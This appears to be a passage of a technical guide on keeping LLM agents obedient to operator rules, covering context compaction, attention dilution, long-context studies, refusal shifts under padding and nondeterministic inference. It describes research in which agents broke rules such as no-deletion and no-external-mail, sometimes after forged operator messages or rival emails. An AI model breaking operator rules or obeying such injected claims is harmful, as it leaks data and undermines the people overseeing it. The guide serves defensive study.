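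Santos-Grueiro reached a similar result by replaying recorded sessions from customer-service and coding agents under increasing pressure on the context. Rules in protected system or agent state always survived, while rules in the ordinary history disappeared, weakened, or survived only because the software exceeded its own limit. The original sessions had used at most 11% of the available space, so the replay shows where rules are safe but does not estimate how often agents lose them in practice.

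The mail assistant's rule has this protection because it is in the system prompt. Rules that the employee adds in the chat, such as "show me replies to customers before you send them", don't have it. A memory file survives compaction if the harness reloads it into each request. If the agent reads the file only once, its text becomes part of the history and the summariser may drop it. This would explain why Tom's Hardware describes OpenClaw's memory file as safe while Chen's memory entries were not.

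Chen proposes pinning rules that are outside the system message. The harness keeps a separate list of these rules, inserts them word for word after each compaction and checks that the new context contains them. With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, or 0.03% of the 160,000-token threshold at which the mail assistant's harness compacts.

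An agent that refused every request would also commit no violations, so Chen tested the models on seven permitted counterparts of the forbidden actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the limit. With pinned rules, the models completed 99% of these actions across 84 episodes, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. These results show no sign that pinning made the models overcautious.

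Zero violations is probably still too optimistic for long tasks, because Chen's agents make one final tool call soon after the rule reappears. In the inbox experiment, the agent continued for many turns after the user restated the rule, sometimes working from a summary that suggested deletion, and it broke the rule in 13% of sessions.

Pinning also requires identifying the rules. A developer can list the company's rules in advance, but employees make up their own while they work. Wang and colleagues tested using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy any standing rule from each incoming user message into a separate list, which the harness adds after each summary. The extractor captured 90 to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history, and adding them raised compliance from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The test had only two possible answers, and the agent chose the compliant one about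 half the time without any rule, so 54% means that the summaries alone had almost no effect.

The extractor takes rules only from user messages. This should keep a stranger's email from adding a rule to the list, if the harness labels the email as tool output, but the extractor also misses rules in policy documents that the agent retrieves. It was weakest on rules about actions, which matter most for security, and missed about 12% of them. Copying one-off requests as if they were standing rules does not lower an extractor's retention figures. The published procedure only adds entries, so a developer would need a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn.

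A long list of rules may not fit in the available space. In one of Santos-Grueiro's overload tests, methods that reinserted or pinned the applicable rules went ahead with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases, without any warning. When the harness first checked whether the complete set would fit, it stopped in all 25 instead. Stopping makes the assistant somewhat less available, so the harness should reserve space for the rules and keep incoming emails from using it up. Otherwise, a sender could halt the assistant by writing long messages.

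The model cannot authenticate a claimed change to a pinned rule, and more space does not fix this weakness. When Chen added a recent message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the pinned rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Stating beside the rule that nothing in the conversation could override it reduced this to 10%, a difference of only four episodes out of 60.

Chen proposes a trusted channel for the operator, outside the text that the model reads. For example, the harness could accept changes to its list of rules only from an administrator who has logged in. That would protect the list, but the false message would still be in the context next to the genuine rule, and the model might follow the false message. A recipient check in the mail server would refuse the outside address even if the model did so.

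## How rules weaken while still in the context

The assistant may follow the mail rule less often as the session grows, even if the harness sends the rule word for word with every request. A developer can search the context to see whether compaction removed the rule, but that check misses this problem because the rule is still there. The usual explanation starts with attention, the same step that makes long inputs require so much computation.

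### How attention divides its weight

To compute the next token, the model gives every token it attends to a score, s, which is higher for tokens that matter more at that point. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The weights add up to 1, so each token added to the context takes some weight from the rest. Researchers call this attention dilution.

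Suppose, for simplicity, that the mail rule is a single token with a score of 10, which adds e^10, or about 22,026, to the sum. A token of neutral text, such as one from a newsletter, scores 0 and adds 1. An email claiming that outside recipients are fine is about the same subject as the rule, so we treat it as a single token that also scores 10.

| Rest of the context | Weight on the rule |
|---|---|
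| 1,000 neutral tokens | 22,026 ÷ 23,026 = 96% |
| 10,000 neutral tokens | 22,026 ÷ 32,026 = 69% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and one rival | 22,026 ÷ 45,052 = 49% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and three rivals | 22,026 ÷ 89,104 = 25% |

One rival takes as much weight as 22,026 neutral tokens. But if neutral tokens scored −5, even 100,000 of them would leave the rule with 97% of the weight. The formula therefore can't be used to tell whether long contexts do harm by themselves, because that depends on how low a trained model scores irrelevant text.

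A real model computes many sets of such weights, in separate units called heads. The weight on a rule is not the probability that the model will obey it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured how much weight small models left on a statement they needed for an answer. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, performance barely dropped until that weight fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. If the same is true of rules, an agent may give little warning before it starts to break one.

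### Finding one fact and reasoning over many

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the weakness widely known. It found that models used a fact more reliably when it was near the start or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. In 2025 Chroma, which makes search databases for AI applications, reported that 18 leading models performed worse as inputs grew, and named the effect context rot. Liu points out that these studies varied length and content together, so they could not show which was responsible.

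Newer models are much better at finding facts in long inputs. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must return the response to one of several similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with eight such requests and inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

Combining many facts is harder. In June 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context with a network of linked nodes. The model must list the nodes that link directly to a given node in one task, and follow chains of links to find all nodes a certain number of links away in the other. The score penalises both missed and wrong nodes.

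| Model and task | About 256,000 tokens | About 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, direct links | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Mythos 5, chains of links | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.5, direct links | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5, chains of links | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives only one long-context result, from ProgramBench, a test in which the agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks on average. Its sessions ranged up to the full million tokens, but the average doesn't show whether it did worse in longer sessions.

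The mail assistant has to find the rule, and it may then have to work out that a mailing list called "finance" includes an outside accountant. Quoting the rule when asked shows only that the assistant can find it.

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad-level maths problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many reasoning tokens as it did without the added text, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell by only 2.5 points. The researchers also inspected reasoning from the open model Qwen3-32B, which described the text as irrelevant and continued with the problem, with no apparent confusion.

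Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work. The researchers tested this directly by cutting the last 64 tokens from almost finished reasoning and having the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text. The mail assistant might similarly skip a final check of the recipient's address, though these experiments covered maths and science questions and did not test standing rules.

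### Prohibitions and requirements in long sessions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents keep following standing rules, in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. On its second turn, it read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

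The clearest decline came from Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, with each percentage based on 30 trials. It included the required incident number every time, so a company that monitored its agent only by counting those numbers would have missed the decline.

Gamage ran the trials in three versions, or arms. Arm A had only the agent's three basic tools. Arm B added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, or half of what the mail assistant's 40 tools take up. Arm C instead added 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, with the same structure but no content about cloud operations or security. If only length weakened the rules, arm C should weaken them as much as arm B.

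It did less. Adding the cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage attributes 62% of the first increase and all of the second to what the descriptions were about. But only these two models went through arm C, and neither is among the four for which Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule. For those four, the first two arms give this picture of the bullet-point ban:

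| Model | Tools added | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Yes | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Nemotron 120B | No | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B | Yes | 43% | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 100% | 97% | 97% |

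Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, broke a rule in only 2 of its 363 trials. Gamage could not establish why it did so this rarely. Long contexts can still impair the model's performance on other tasks. Rodionov and colleagues found that its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 72.7% to 67.0% when text by Shakespeare was placed before them.

The difference between prohibitions and requirements is less clear than the main result suggests. Mistral almost never used the banned word "however", even at turn 25. Without the extra tools, Qwen 3.5 met the requirement to end each response with an audit mark in only 23 to 47% of trials. The ban on bullet points may have failed so often because models tend to use them in long reports. Requirements also have an advantage because each reply that includes the incident number gives the agent another example to copy. Once a few replies contain bullet points,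 the model may copy those too, which Gamage acknowledges could inflate the measured decline.

### The safe turn depth

Gamage proposes a number called the safe turn depth, the point at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Let t1 be the last tested turn with compliance above 50% and t2 the first below it, with compliance rates c1 and c2:

safe turn depth = t1 + (c1 − 0.5) ÷ (c1 − c2) × (t2 − t1)

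With the extra tools, Mistral followed the ban on bullet points in 16 of 30 trials at turn 10 and 11 of 30 at turn 13:

10 + (0.533 − 0.5) ÷ (0.533 − 0.367) × 3 = 10.6 turns

The 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 16.7 turns is too wide to use for setting a session limit. The published figure for Qwen 3.5 is 7.1 turns, but this matches only the trials without extra tools. In the trials with extra tools, compliance had already fallen to 10% at turn 5.

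The name "safe turn depth" is also misleading for a security rule, because an agent at that depth breaks the rule half the time. A company that can tolerate one external email in a hundred would need a threshold of 99%, but 30 trials per depth are far too few to find where an agent meets it, because even 30 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 10%.

Gamage suggests converting the depth into a token budget because the number of tokens, unlike the number of turns, predicted failures. For Mistral, the budget comes to about 15,000 tokens. The mail assistant's system prompt and tool descriptions alone take up 23,280 tokens, so it would exceed that budget before reading any email.

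### From formatting rules to security rules

All eight rules Gamage tested are about formatting, because a program can check them exactly. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing credentials, since both appear in the context and suppress something the model might otherwise write. But a model writing a long report has a strong tendency to use bullet points and no comparable tendency to print passwords. Gamage proposes testing security rules next.

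The paper discusses rules in system prompts, but its agent received them as tool output when it read a file on the user's instruction. Models trained to give tool output little authority might follow the same rules more closely in a system prompt.

In the earlier experiments on actions, Chen's tests and the inbox experiment, agents broke no rules before compaction. Contexts in the inbox experiment grew to about 100,000 tokens, compared with about 35,000 in Gamage's longest trials. But Chen's histories were short, and the inbox agent was still reading mail at that stage. Together, these experiments suggest that rules about actions weaken less than rules about style, and that the 73% and 33% figures should not be used as estimates for the mail rule.

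The general decline does appear elsewhere. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, found that compliance fell over time even with a single rule. It also found that models complied less with rules that accumulated during the conversation than with the same kind of rules given all at once. In *StateWise* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B followed 89% of the active rules on the first turn and 65% on the eighth. It also sometimes kept following rules that the user had withdrawn.

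Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better at keeping to earlier constraints when the user adds new requests. Neither statement includes compliance rates by session length, which a defender would need to decide how long to let sessions run.

### Refusals that rise or fall

A company's own rules are in the context, while a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests come mostly from training. Long contexts can disturb these refusals too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks, such as fraud, and harmless versions of the same tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding (text the agent did not need).

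With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10%, but the results section gives it as about half the starting level. A developer therefore can't predict from a test on one model whether padding will raise or lower another model's refusal rate.

GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high as padding grew. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the steadiest task performance, losing only 10 points on harmless tasks, but it began to refuse more often near the limit of its context window.

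More refusals did not necessarily mean a safer model. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so some of its refusals may reflect confusion. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but at 200,000 tokens it failed every harmless task, so it was unlikely to complete harmful ones either. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore scored how much of each harmful task the agents carried out as well as how often they refused. They also found a few refusals that came after the agent had begun to call tools, which could be too late to stop an email from being sent, for example.

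The researchers used the models through outside services that may have applied their own safety filters, and those filters could have caused part of the change. The models are also a year or more old, and the direction of the change may differ in their successors.

### Length or competition

Liu's study tests the two explanations most directly. It asked five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Liu changed only the surrounding text, keeping the context length and the statement's position fixed. When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at least 96% of questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens. When it was statements of the same form about other codes, the model answered 11 to 21% correctly at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

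Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. In shorter contexts without such a conflict, accuracy was 97 to 100%, depending on the model, but with at least one conflict it was 25 to 52%. Statements that shared only the format made almost no difference. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the right statement explained 35 to 58% of the variation in performance, compared with 2 to 8% for length. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this is a correlation.

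The experiment has a weakness as evidence about attention. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, nothing indicates which is correct. Even a reader with perfect attention would have to guess, and would be right half the time with one conflicting code and less often with more. A mail assistant could in principle do better, because the company's rule and the stranger's claim arrive under different roles.

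In an experiment by Du and colleagues, accuracy fell even though the added text was hidden from the model's attention, leaving gaps where it had been. Liu concludes that the gaps themselves caused the drop, since they never occur in training. The result had seemed to show that length does harm even when no other text competes for the model's attention. Liu repeated the procedure with 30,000 hidden tokens and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But in the code-finding task, hiding neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it.

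This argument is good for retrieval but less conclusive for reasoning. Liu has no MMLU results with visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens, and even at that length, padding with blank space cut one model's score from 59% to 36%. Shakespeare's plays lowered the accuracy of much larger models on maths problems, although the plays do not compete with those problems in Liu's sense. Irrelevant text therefore does seem to do some harm on reasoning tasks, even when it doesn't conflict with them.

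The agent studies support both explanations. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano did worst when the padding was other task descriptions, which fits the competition explanation. But random tokens did more harm than Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task, which competition doesn't explain. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for answers to difficult questions. At similar context lengths, the agents gave up or guessed more often when the context held more failed attempts. They also did so more often in longer contexts with a similar share of failed attempts. Harder questions produce both long contexts and failures, so the study cannot fully separate the causes.

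Context length alone also does not explain Gamage's Mistral results well. From turn 10 onwards, adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions made no consistent difference to the model's compliance with the ban on bullet points. The model's own earlier bullet points may have weakened the ban more than the added length did.

For the mail assistant, the most worrying text is therefore a message about who may receive mail. Even a short one could work, so an attacker does not need to fill the context. The amount of text still matters when the assistant has to reason about a recipient. As Gamage warns, an attacker who can register tools could add a lot of text through harmless-looking tool descriptions, which contain nothing for an injection filter to block.

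### Controls and how far researchers have tested them

**Repeating the rule near the decision.** The harness can add the rule again just before the model chooses an action. Gamage states that this restores compliance but reports no trial of it. In the inbox experiment, there were fewer deletions after the user restated the rule, but most summaries had lost it, so the benefit came largely from restoring a missing rule. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives one example in which every input contained the rule. The model broke a formatting rule at turn 4 but followed it again at turn 10, when an ordinary set-up was still breaking it. Hadeliya and colleagues' agents also did better when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions closer to where the agents acted.

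This is thin evidence, but repeating the rule takes few tokens. If the rule were 47 tokens long, like Chen's pinned text, repeating it after each of the mail assistant's 54 emails would add 2,538 tokens, about as much as one more email. The harness should insert a stored copy of the rule rather than have the model write it out. In *StateWise*, compliance got worse when Llama 3.1 8B wrote out the active rules before each answer, and its list was correct only 0.3% of the time. A larger model would presumably do better, but a stored copy doesn't depend on the model's ability to reproduce the rules.

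**Shorter sessions.** Xia and colleagues tested several ways to keep an agent's context short. One method kept only the latest three turns in full and dropped older tool results. It raised the accuracy of the open model GLM-4.7 from 65.6% to 80.2% on a benchmark that uses a fixed collection of documents. Telling the agents to continue after they gave up or guessed made almost no difference. These tests measured correct answers, not obedience to rules. Some of the methods also use summaries, which can delete a rule. The mail assistant could avoid that risk by starting a new session, with the full system prompt, for each batch of emails.

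Gamage's first two arms in effect test whether giving a model fewer tools helps it keep following a rule. At turn 5, leaving out the 20 extra tools raised compliance with the ban on bullet points from 50% to 73% for Mistral and from 10% to 60% for Qwen 3.5. By turn 25, it made no difference for Mistral and almost none for Qwen. Removing tools may therefore help most in short sessions, and it does not replace a limit on session length.

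**Removing contradictory material.** Liu recommends resolving conflicts before text reaches the model, and the code-finding results suggest that this could matter more than cutting length. None of these studies tested whether it protects a standing rule. It is also hard to automate for incoming mail, because a program would have to recognise that a sentence contradicts the rule, and a model doing that job would be reading the same hostile text. It is easier to start with the developer's own system prompts, memory files and tool descriptions, which a person can read through before the agent runs. These can also contradict one another, like the "be proactive" instructions that Yue tried to remove from OpenClaw's files.

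## Why the same input gives different outputs, and how to make inference repeatable

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer. The assistant has the mail rule in its context and refuses. The next day the employee makes the same request, with the same rule in the same place, and the assistant sends the contract. Four kinds of variation could explain the different results, and each needs a different remedy.

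In sampling, the software deliberately picks each token partly at random. Numerical differences arise because computers can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. The provider may also have changed the model, or a hidden prompt that it adds to requests, without telling the company. The assistant's tools may have returned something new, for example because another email had arrived. In the last two cases, the request looks the same to the employee, but the model or its context has changed.

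Small differences between outputs can grow in an agent, because each output becomes part of the next input. In the inbox experiment, for example, only some summaries kept the user's rule.

### Sampling and temperature

Before it chooses a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, s. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the same softmax formula that attention uses, except that it first divides each score by a setting called the temperature, T:

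probability of token i = e^(s_i ÷ T) ÷ (e^(s_1 ÷ T) + e^(s_2 ÷ T) + … + e^(s_n ÷ T))

For simplicity, suppose that only three first tokens are possible when the employee asks the model to send the contract. One begins a refusal, one begins a question to the employee, and one begins a call to the sending tool.

| The token begins | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
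| A refusal | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| A question | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| The forbidden tool call | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature cuts the violation rate from one in 11 to one in 63. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. With this method, the assistant in this example would always refuse.

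But a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, whether or not it is safe. If a stranger's email had raised the tool call's score to 2 and lowered the refusal's to 0, the violation rate would be 66.5% at temperature 1, 86.7% at 0.5 and 100% at zero.

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before choosing one. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, the forbidden call in the table could not occur at temperature 1, since the other two tokens reach 91%. This filtering does not replace a recipient check, because a slightly higher score would make the call possible again.

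Random choices can still be repeatable. Software usually computes its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*, most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models, use the seed to generate a noise value, g, for every token. They then choose the token with the highest total:

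s_i + T × g_i

If a seed gives noise of 0.3 for the refusal, 0.1 for the question and 2.6 for the tool call, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.3, 1.1 and 2.6, and the assistant sends the contract. It will do this every time with that seed, as long as the scores stay the same. At temperature 0.5 with the same noise, the totals are 2.15, 1.05 and 1.3, and it refuses.

Customers of commercial models often can't control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and OpenRouter's gateway, which passes requests to many providers, ignores them. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. A harness that still sends a temperature of zero through such a gateway may therefore get ordinary random sampling and no error message. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reports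 that two small GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

Setting a seed may not make answers repeatable either. Microsoft describes the seed setting on its hosted OpenAI models as best effort. Two requests with the same seed and the same system fingerprint (a code that identifies the provider's configuration) can still produce different answers. Longer answers are generally less repeatable.

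### Why temperature zero is not enough

With greedy decoding, the same scores always produce the same token. The scores themselves can change slightly, however, because the result of a sum on a computer depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives this example in its September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

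(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The usual format keeps about 16 digits. Writing 1e20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1, and subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

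LLMs usually compute in shorter formats, where rounding is much coarser. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

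Such an error rarely matters when one token is much more probable than the rest, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words, and each generated the rest of its answer from a different text.

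### How server load changes the answer

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations in an LLM's response almost never add results from the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) in the order they arrive. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. It therefore argues that timing is not the main cause of the changing order. Timing is a common explanation, and the company quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues. A GPU has many cores working at once, and if it added their results as they arrived, the order would depend on which core finished first.

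According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same input gives different outputs mainly because the number of requests that the server handles together varies. Servers process requests in batches to use their GPUs efficiently, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The arithmetic is done by small GPU programs called kernels, which divide up the work differently for different batch sizes to keep it fast. In a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so requests in a shared batch can affect one another's answers.

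The server would give identical answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But a customer can't see or control the other requests, so to the customer the answers vary unpredictably.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City". Both are true, so the difference is harmless here, but in the mail assistant a near tie could be between asking the employee a question and calling a tool.

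The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same numerical result whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

These kernels always divide a sum in the same way. Attention was the hardest case, because attention over a long context is slow unless several cores share the work. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and use a different number of parts under another. The batch-invariant version uses a fixed part size instead. If that size is 256 tokens, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and a remainder of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

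This diagnosis is useful to a defender because it identifies a cause that software can fix. It also fits the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and hardware between runs but explain the variation differently.

### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answer to a given problem also varied in BF16, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that do not reason at length before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points.

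A model's accuracy can stay steady even when the text of its answers varies. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, yet its answers diverged at some token on over 90% of the problems. In FP32, they diverged on 2.2%. A team that tracks only its agent's average success rate could therefore miss large changes in what the agent does. The study did not cover models above 70 billion parameters, so its percentages may not apply to the largest systems.

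FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision makes rounding errors so small that they seldom change a token, but it doesn't keep the order of addition constant as batch-invariant kernels do.

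Numerical precision also matters when a company tries to reproduce an incident on another server. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that greedy outputs can differ between precisions. Its proposed correction reduces the differences but does not guarantee identical outputs, and it adds less than 4% to response time in small batches.

### What deterministic serving costs

In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server running the small model Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Two widely used open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes.

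LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the three attention implementations tested, and between 24 and 55% across all three. In 50 trials with prompts of different lengths taken from one long text, normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while deterministic mode always gave one. In deterministic mode, setting a seed also makes outputs repeatable at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. A company that used it for all its traffic would need roughly a third more hardware.

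vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes that engine's mode as a beta feature and gives no figure for the slowdown. The developers have tested it on a list of models that includes gpt-oss-120b and several large DeepSeek models. A single setting turns it on, but only for someone who runs the server, so customers of a closed model depend on the provider.

The slowdown can also spread to users who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which one request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, cutting throughput by 56%. The paper proposes generating tokens with the fast kernels and verifying them afterwards. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to repeatable sizes, so the server can keep using most of its fast kernels.

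Batch size is only one of the things that vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if it always computes the same scores, down to the last bit, when the model, configuration, prompt and seed are fixed. The paper tests vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server cuts long prompts into chunks, whether it generates a text or reads it back in, and whether it reuses stored keys and values from an earlier request. The table totals the results of all four tests, with 784 comparisons for each model.

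| Engine and mode | Identical for Llama 3.1 8B | Identical for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative implementations of attention. The deterministic modes worked well for Llama, with one exception, but none was fully repeatable for Gemma. vLLM's published list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. A team should therefore check its own model and settings rather than assume that a mode called "deterministic" will give repeatable results. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say the mismatches are not necessarily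 bugs.

SGLang's exception with Llama is relevant to replaying agent sessions. When SGLang used Triton, only 3 of 384 scores matched between text the server had generated and the same text processed as input. During the original session, a server may keep the keys and values it computed while generating an earlier reply. In a later replay, the server processes that reply as input and could get slightly different numbers.

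Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, whose outputs matched in every comparison on seven models. They also proved mathematically that it is deterministic, assuming the compiler and the GPU work as specified. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than the ordinary modes.

### What repeatability helps with

When an agent has done something forbidden, such as sending out a contract, an investigator can try to reproduce it. On a deterministic server, the recorded context and original settings should produce the same tool call. The investigator can then remove a suspicious email from the context and run the request again. If the agent no longer sends the contract, the email probably contributed. One comparison is weak evidence, because removing a harmless newsletter might also change the result if two possible next tokens had nearly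 equal scores. Removing several harmless emails of similar length, one at a time, would show how easily the result changes.

Repeatable inference also makes regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, easier to interpret. If a developer rewords the system prompt and an answer changes, they know that server load was not the reason. Without repeatable inference, a difference of a few points between two versions may mean nothing, as the 9-point spread on the mathematics problems shows.

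A repeatable system can still fail the same way every time. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned scores of zero and the same token would meet their definition. Likewise, a mail assistant that always follows a particular malicious email is deterministic. This makes its behaviour easier to study, but it also helps the attacker, because a message that worked once will work again in the same context.

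A fixed seed can also make a test misleading. In the three-token example, the assistant breaks the rule in 9% of runs at temperature 1. A test with one fixed seed has a 91% chance of passing, and if it passes once, it will pass every time. Employees whose requests use other seeds will still see violations about 9% of the time. A fixed seed is useful for checking whether a change altered a known case, but estimating failure rates requires many runs with different seeds.

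Determinism also guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and the mail assistant hardly ever receives the same context twice. The date changes, new emails arrive, and people phrase requests differently. Wording alone can have a large effect, as it did in the file-deletion experiments, and deterministic kernels don't prevent this. The recipient check in the harness or mail server does not depend on the wording, the seed or the rounding.

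### Checking which model a provider ran

A company learns little from testing one model if it deploys another, even if both have the same name. Many businesses rent open-weight models from hosting providers, which can save money by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) or by substituting a smaller model. Differences can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of providers serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' tool-calling behaviour matched that of a reference version by only 61 to 72%. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts produced Thai or Chinese characters.

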